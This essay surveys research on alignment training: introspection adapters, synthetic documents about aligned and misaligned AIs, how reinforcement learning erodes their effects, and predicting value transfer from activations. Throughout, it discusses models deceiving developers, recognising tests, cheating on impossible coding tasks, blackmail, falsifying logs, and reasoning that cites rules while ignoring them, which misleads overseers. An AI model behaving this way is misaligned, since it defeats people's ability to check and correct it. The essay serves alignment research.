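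If self-reports are unreliable, developers might train models to make better ones. But developers lack correct answers to train on, because nobody knows in advance what a model should report about its own internal state. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) create these answers by fine-tuning many copies of a model, each with a behaviour they have chosen, such as playing down medical problems. They then train one small set of extra weights, the adapter, which makes every copy state what it learned.

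The adapter also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways, and it achieved the best result so far on an existing test of auditing methods. It could help check directly whether the stories have taught a model to stay honest under pressure or only to sound composed. But it reports lasting behaviours, not what the model represents at a given moment, and its accuracy depends on how closely the behaviour resembles those used to train it.

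Some researchers want introspection to improve a model as well as describe it. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues that training a model to be faithful to a short explanation of itself would make it more predictable, because the requirement favours behaviour that a short explanation can capture. Suppose a model says it stops when a task is impossible, but it cheats instead. Training that penalises the mismatch could teach it either to admit cheating or to stop cheating. Either change would make the report accurate, and which was easier would depend only on the reward for the task itself.

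Developers could train models to notice a state such as desperation and respond by pausing or asking for help, much as people learn to notice anger before acting on it. They could also put probe readings in the model's context, such as a note that its last message showed signs of desperation. The model would then not have to detect the state itself, and it could respond without being rewarded for a lower reading. Nobody yet knows whether models would behave better with such notes.

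Critics doubt that introspection has any advantage over outside tools. People rely on each other's reports because they can't read each other's brains, but developers can read every activation. A verbaliser starts with the same weights as the model and is also trained to read activations, so it should recover at least as much as the model can. Self-reports also depend on what the model has learned to say. If training rewarded low reports of desperation, the model could stop reporting it without becoming less desperate. Rewarding agreement with a probe would be safer, but the reports could then repeat the probe's mistakes and would no longer be independent evidence. Better self-knowledge might also help a deceptive model tell when it is being tested.

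### Whether models will distrust fabricated documents

Even if synthetic documents change a model as intended today, a more capable model might recognise where they came from. Variengien (2026), in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that such documents are easy to spot because a language model wrote them and nothing else in the training data refers to them. Any personality the model gets from later training then has to fit what it knows about its own training. One personality that fits is a familiar fictional character, the child who rebels after discovering that their parents hid the truth about the world. A model that identified with this character might distrust its developers and deceive them. Variengien calls the argument speculative and reports no experiment in which a model behaves this way.

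The argument requires several steps, and commenters questioned most of them. A model probably can't reason about its training during pretraining, when it has no settled identity. After pretraining, it would have to remember the documents in detail and object to them in particular, even though developers use synthetic text for many other purposes. Variengien answers that documents about well-behaved AIs interfere with a model's view of the world, unlike text for teaching skills.

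The existing evidence doesn't settle the question. One commenter pointed out that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Variengien replied that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, while one project that trained on documents about AI during pretraining used 11 billion. Llama also differed in how it represented genuine facts and claims that contradict basic knowledge. Variengien expects larger models, which have more detailed knowledge, to make the same distinction with synthetic documents about AI.

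Developers can avoid much of the problem by not deceiving the model. Openly fictional stories make no false claims about the world, and the ones Anthropic used still reduced misbehaviour. "Anthropic wants Claude to stay calm under pressure" is true however Claude behaves, but "Claude stays calm under pressure" may be false when the developer writes it and become true only if the training works. Anthropic trained models on documents with both kinds of wording.

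A transcript of a podcast that never took place is a fabrication even if everything in it about Claude is accurate, and documents that imitate ordinary web material were among Anthropic's most effective. The obvious remedy is to tell the model during training that the documents are synthetic and why the developer wrote them. The commenter who proposed this doubted that the disclosure would make the documents less effective. Training on Slocum and colleagues' tagged documents instilled most of their claims in Llama, but the tag didn't explain what the documents were. A direct test would train two models on the same documents, one with that explanation and one without, and compare their recitation, self-descriptions, internal representations and behavior.

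## How far the effects reach and how long they last

Suppose a small model learns from documents about honest AIs to admit when a programming task is impossible. It might admit this in conversation but not when it works alone with tools, or it might stop admitting it after a month of reinforcement learning on other coding tasks. The same documents might have no effect on a model 50 times larger. Whether an effect transfers to new situations, whether it lasts through further training and whether it also occurs in larger models are separate questions, but experiments often change two or three of these conditions at once, which makes a disappointing result hard to interpret.

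### Pretraining on documents about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch that differed only in the material about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text after filtering out most of the material on AI, which removed about 9% of the documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes choices. The AIs choose well in one set of synthetic documents and badly in the other, and both sets include the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

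The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers based the other 1,503 on textbook chapters and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

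| What the model read about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs eliminated 80% of the misaligned choices on the questions they covered and 85% on the others, so the effect didn't weaken. But the two sets of questions are very similar. The same language model wrote both, in the same two-option format and on the same themes. All four models had also trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions.

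All four models then went through the same assistant training, using demonstrations and preference pairs that included some safety examples. The effect survived this training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misaligned AIs also did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily target a bad tendency if the model has seen many examples of it.

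The documents can work even when added late. Adding 500 million tokens of them at the very end of base training led to misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when the researchers spread about ten times as many throughout. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing model, which takes much less compute. Average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability fell by two to four points.

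The models were too small to test as agents, and the researchers trained each only once, without reinforcement learning. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment in which Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on these documents. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, around 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question answering. They left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

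On the original study's multiple-choice questions, the model trained on text about aligned AIs did best of the three and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The researchers also ran seven chat tests. One resampled the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to provoke deception, and another was a version of the blackmail scenario. The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five tests. Documents about aligned AIs worked better on the blackmail test, while documents about misaligned AIs worked better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both copies scored at least as well as the third copy on every chat test.

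The agentic tests included some of Apollo Research's scenarios, which measure whether a model secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose, and programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Average scores for the three models didn't differ significantly. The model trained on text about aligned AIs did best on the tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents.

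Two effects may be mixed together here. Let A be the score after documents about aligned AIs, M the score after documents about misaligned AIs, and B the score with neither. Then we can separate the effect of reading about the topic at all from the effect of which way the AIs in the documents behave:

topic effect = (A + M)/2 − B

direction effect = (A − M)/2

With invented scores of A = 90, M = 80 and B = 85, the topic effect is 0 and the direction effect is 5, which is roughly the pattern on the multiple-choice questions. With A = 80, M = 80 and B = 70, the topic effect is 10 and the direction effect is 0, which is closer to the chat results. A developer who compared only A with B in this second case would conclude that stories about good AIs had improved the model, but would miss that stories about bad AIs improved it just as much.

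OpenAI has no good explanation for the topic effect. One hypothesis is that training on text about alignment failures of any kind makes those failures more prominent to the model, so reinforcement learning needs fewer examples to teach it to avoid them. That would also fit the earlier finding that a model trained on text about misaligned AIs improved more than expected during assistant training.

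### Why Anthropic had better results

Two months later, Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude why* that training on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs greatly reduced blackmail, although these texts looked nothing like the test. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because documents about aligned AIs also helped OpenAI's model on blackmail, the one test they share. Anthropic might have found weaker effects if it had run OpenAI's other chat tests on models trained only on documents.

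The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's each describe a choice in a particular scenario, whereas Anthropic's mostly discuss a character and its values. The more likely reason for the different results is that Anthropic's documents describe one consistent character. OpenAI's example document is about an AI monitor called Astra, and a model that reads about hundreds of thousands of unrelated AIs has less reason to treat any of them as a description of itself. The use of scenarios is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI's documents also gave the AI's reasons, and Baines and colleagues found in the crew-assignment experiment that worked examples made documents more effective.

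The lack of safety training in OpenAI's experiment probably isn't the main reason the results differed. Anthropic gave its models only a small set of general conversations before measuring how its documents affected blackmail, and the effect was still large. The amount of text isn't an obvious explanation either, since both companies used about the same amount (just over 300 million tokens in Anthropic's case). Other possible explanations are that the models may have differed in size and that Anthropic mixed many kinds of documents.

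The models may also have noticed that they were being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that its documents could have made the models better at spotting tests instead of better behaved. This could explain why both sets of documents improved the blackmail score, since both describe AIs under scrutiny. It doesn't explain as easily why the agentic scores didn't improve too, unless those tests were more realistic and so harder to spot.

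The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built could show whether models suspect a test more often after reading the documents. Reading the models' written reasoning wouldn't be enough, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. If models do suspect tests more often, a developer should discount some of the improvement in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's results.

### What reinforcement learning does to the effect

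Anthropic measured most of the effects of its documents before reinforcement learning, and when it did add reinforcement learning, it rewarded the values the documents taught. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in maths and coding, and it concluded that additional reinforcement learning affected results on the chat and agentic tests more than the choice of documents did.

The documents' effect can persist through training even when the gap between models shrinks. Suppose two models choose the aligned action 60% and 75% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 and 3. If reinforcement learning multiplies both by 20, the odds become 30 and 60, or 96.8% and 98.4%. The gap has fallen from 15 points to less than two, but the second model's odds are still twice the first's. A harder test could widen the gap again.

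Some of OpenAI's results fit this account. Blackmail was the only chat test on which scores didn't improve during reinforcement learning, and also the one on which documents about aligned AIs kept an advantage. Scores on the multiple-choice questions didn't rise much either, and the gap between the models remained. But the account can't explain why documents about misaligned AIs sometimes worked better, since multiplying both odds by the same number never reverses their order.

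Baines and colleagues compared training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning more directly. They trained a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then taught it to assign crews using only cases where the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the model learned from demonstrations, it later followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model trained on unrelated documents. When it learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

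Reinforcement learning can therefore change which motive a model adopts even when the reward favours neither motive, possibly because the model has to discover good answers for itself. Finding the lowest price is simpler than applying several rules in order, so the model may learn that strategy first and keep it, since the reward doesn't favour switching.

When the model wrote out its reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after 256 steps of it. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It still had the information, but its decision no longer depended on it, so a developer who searched the reasoning for references to the charter would have been misled.

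Older research suggests that what a model learns early should last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. Tice and colleagues describe the same work as showing that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. If so, the effects of training on documents should outlast those of training on demonstrations, especially if a developer includes the documents throughout pretraining.

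In the crew assignments, by contrast, 164 contrary demonstrations outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The results probably differ because of whether the later training bears on the same choice. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents persisted through further training on harmless material, which gave the model no reason to change how it resolved such dilemmas. The contrary demonstrations showed the model exactly what to do when the charter and profit conflict. Even when the demonstrations were balanced, with 10% favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit, models trained on either kind of documents followed their original motive less.

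Training on unrelated skills is therefore less of a threat than training that occasionally rewards the wrong motive. Coding tasks with faulty tests are a realistic example of the latter, because they reward cheating in the kind of situation where the documents call for honesty.

### Larger models and more documents

The crew-assignment experiments are the most systematic evidence on scale. Baines and colleagues varied the total size of the training documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and used models with 12 billion, 27 billion and 110 billion weights. In all three models, changing the mix of demonstrations affected behaviour more than even a large change in the number of documents. All three were also sensitive to a few contrary examples. A smaller Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, didn't respond to the documents at any amount tested, up to 50 million tokens.

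A model may therefore need to reach a certain size before documents affect what it does, but making models even larger hasn't made the effect robust. This evidence comes from a single artificial task, though, and the researchers deliberately gave the models much less assistant training than a leading developer would.

OpenAI's experiment shows that a small model's results didn't carry over to a more realistic training process. It differed from the original study in model size, amount of pretraining, proportion of documents and kind of later training, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. Because it didn't vary size alone, it doesn't establish that the method fails in larger models, although it is sometimes treated as evidence of this.

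It is also unclear in theory whether the effects should last longer in larger models. According to Tice and colleagues, Ji's group found that the pull of pretraining grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. Well-chosen documents could therefore have a more durable effect in a large model. But if developers add the same number of documents to a much larger collection, the model could equally be harder to move away from what the rest of the collection says about AI.

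### Predicting transfer from activations

Running a full experiment for every value in a constitution would be very expensive, so researchers have tried to predict, before training, which other behaviours a given kind of training will affect.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, began with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of a model on individual values, then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how often the model acted on some second value before training, and a′ is how often it did so afterwards, the transfer to that value is

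G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least as large as a

G = (a′ − a)/a otherwise

Suppose a model acts considerately in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it to be honest raises this to 80%, the training has closed half of the gap to 100%, so G is 0.5. If the figure instead falls to 30%, the model acts considerately half as often as before, so G is −0.5.

The researchers calculated this for 49 trained values and all 66 tested ones, which produced a 49-by-66 matrix. They made eight of these matrices, one for each combination of four models (with 7 to 32 billion weights) and two training methods (demonstrations and preference pairs).

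They then tried to predict the matrices from the untrained models. The best methods used activations, for example by extracting a persona vector for each value and measuring how similar the vectors were. These predictions reached a correlation of 0.45 with the actual transfer. Comparing written descriptions of the values, on the assumption that training on one will affect others with similar meanings, gave a correlation of only 0.05.

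No method that relies on a single similarity score could have scored above about 0.89 because, as with steering, such a score can't capture effects that differ in each direction. Activations scored 0.45, so they account for about 20% of the variation in the rankings (0.45²), out of a possible 79% (0.89²). This can help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but it can't replace the tests.

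The failure of written descriptions matters for anyone drafting a constitution, because two values that sound compatible in writing may still conflict in training. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

Activations also gave some indication of how firmly a model would hold its values. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into each trained model's conversations. Models were more likely to return to their values when the persona vectors for those values were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions had no clear relationship with whether models returned to their values. The test covers pressure within a conversation, so it doesn't show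 whether a coherent set of values would survive further training.

### Emergent misalignment weakens with distance

A similar approach works better for emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on data such as insecure code and bad medical advice, then gave them 822 ordinary user requests that a model could answer harmfully. For each request, they measured how far the original model's activation was from its average activation on the training prompts, using

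distance = 1 − cosine similarity

If the average training activation in a toy model is (3, 4), a request with activation (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with it, and so a cosine distance of 0.04. A request with activation (4, −3) is at a right angle to the average, so its cosine distance is 1.

The further a request was from the training prompts, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. It was close to zero in the original models, so the pattern wasn't simply due to some requests inviting more harmful answers than others. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the results over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the layer that worked best.

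Part of the distance reflects the format of a request. Three of the four datasets consist of people asking for advice, and open-ended requests tended to be closer to them. When the researchers rewrote training data as code instead of advice, the harmful content hardly changed but looked less like the test questions, and emergent misalignment fell by about half on average.

Li, Dai and colleagues argue that this is evidence against the idea that emergently misaligned models have adopted a generally evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil in a system prompt, distance no longer consistently predicted harmfulness. OpenAI's earlier finding of a "toxic persona" direction may still be compatible with this, since fine-tuning could activate such a persona more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

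Distance failed to predict the effects of one small change in wording, however. Adding a random word fragment to the end of a question barely changes its meaning, but across 200 such additions the models' average harmfulness scores varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores predicted these changes much better, but a developer can obtain those scores only after training. A safe answer to one wording of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another wording safely.

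In both these results and OpenAI's, the effect was strongest near the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations, so it's an open question whether distance from the training data would also predict where documents about good AIs stop working. If it did, developers could find the situations where their documents don't work and write more documents about those.

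### How far each method carries

Anthropic has published some of the most encouraging results on transfer, but its researchers don't consider the problem solved. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Lindsey's assessment is an overall judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from people who can examine both the training and the failures. It is consistent with the blackmail results, which cover only one kind of situation.

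Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly for documents. Documents can affect a model's behaviour in tests that don't resemble them. They can also change what the model learns from later demonstrations, as Li and colleagues showed with model spec midtraining. These effects survive some further training, but contrary examples or reinforcement learning can outweigh them.

Editing activations along a direction found in one setting may not have the same effect in another. Li, Dai and colleagues found a case where it had the opposite effect. They fine-tuned an Olmo model on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers to standard questions were then misaligned. Deleting a misalignment direction extracted from that model reduced this to 1.30%. Deleting one extracted from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%, even though both copies had started from the same model.

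Earlier work had found that such directions were very similar across datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for datasets of advice or ordinary chat, where the cosine similarity was about 0.8, but found a similarity close to zero between medical advice and insecure code. A developer who reuses a direction should therefore retest it on each new model, even one that differs only in its fine-tuning.

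Preventative steering has done better on new questions, and it almost eliminated emergent misalignment outside the subject of the training data. Those tests used only questions and answers, so they are weak evidence of how it would work on long tasks with tools. The protection also may not last, because misalignment returned with longer training when researchers constrained a fixed set of features.

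There is less evidence on whether the effects of training on a probe's score transfer. Goodfire's model made fewer false claims after this training, but the researchers measured this on long factual answers, the kind of task it had trained on. This doesn't show whether the model would also report its own work more honestly as a coding agent, or whether the improvement would last through another round of training. The probe's scores alone wouldn't be enough to answer either question, because representation drift might change what they mean, and a probe trained on factual answers may not detect a false report about code.
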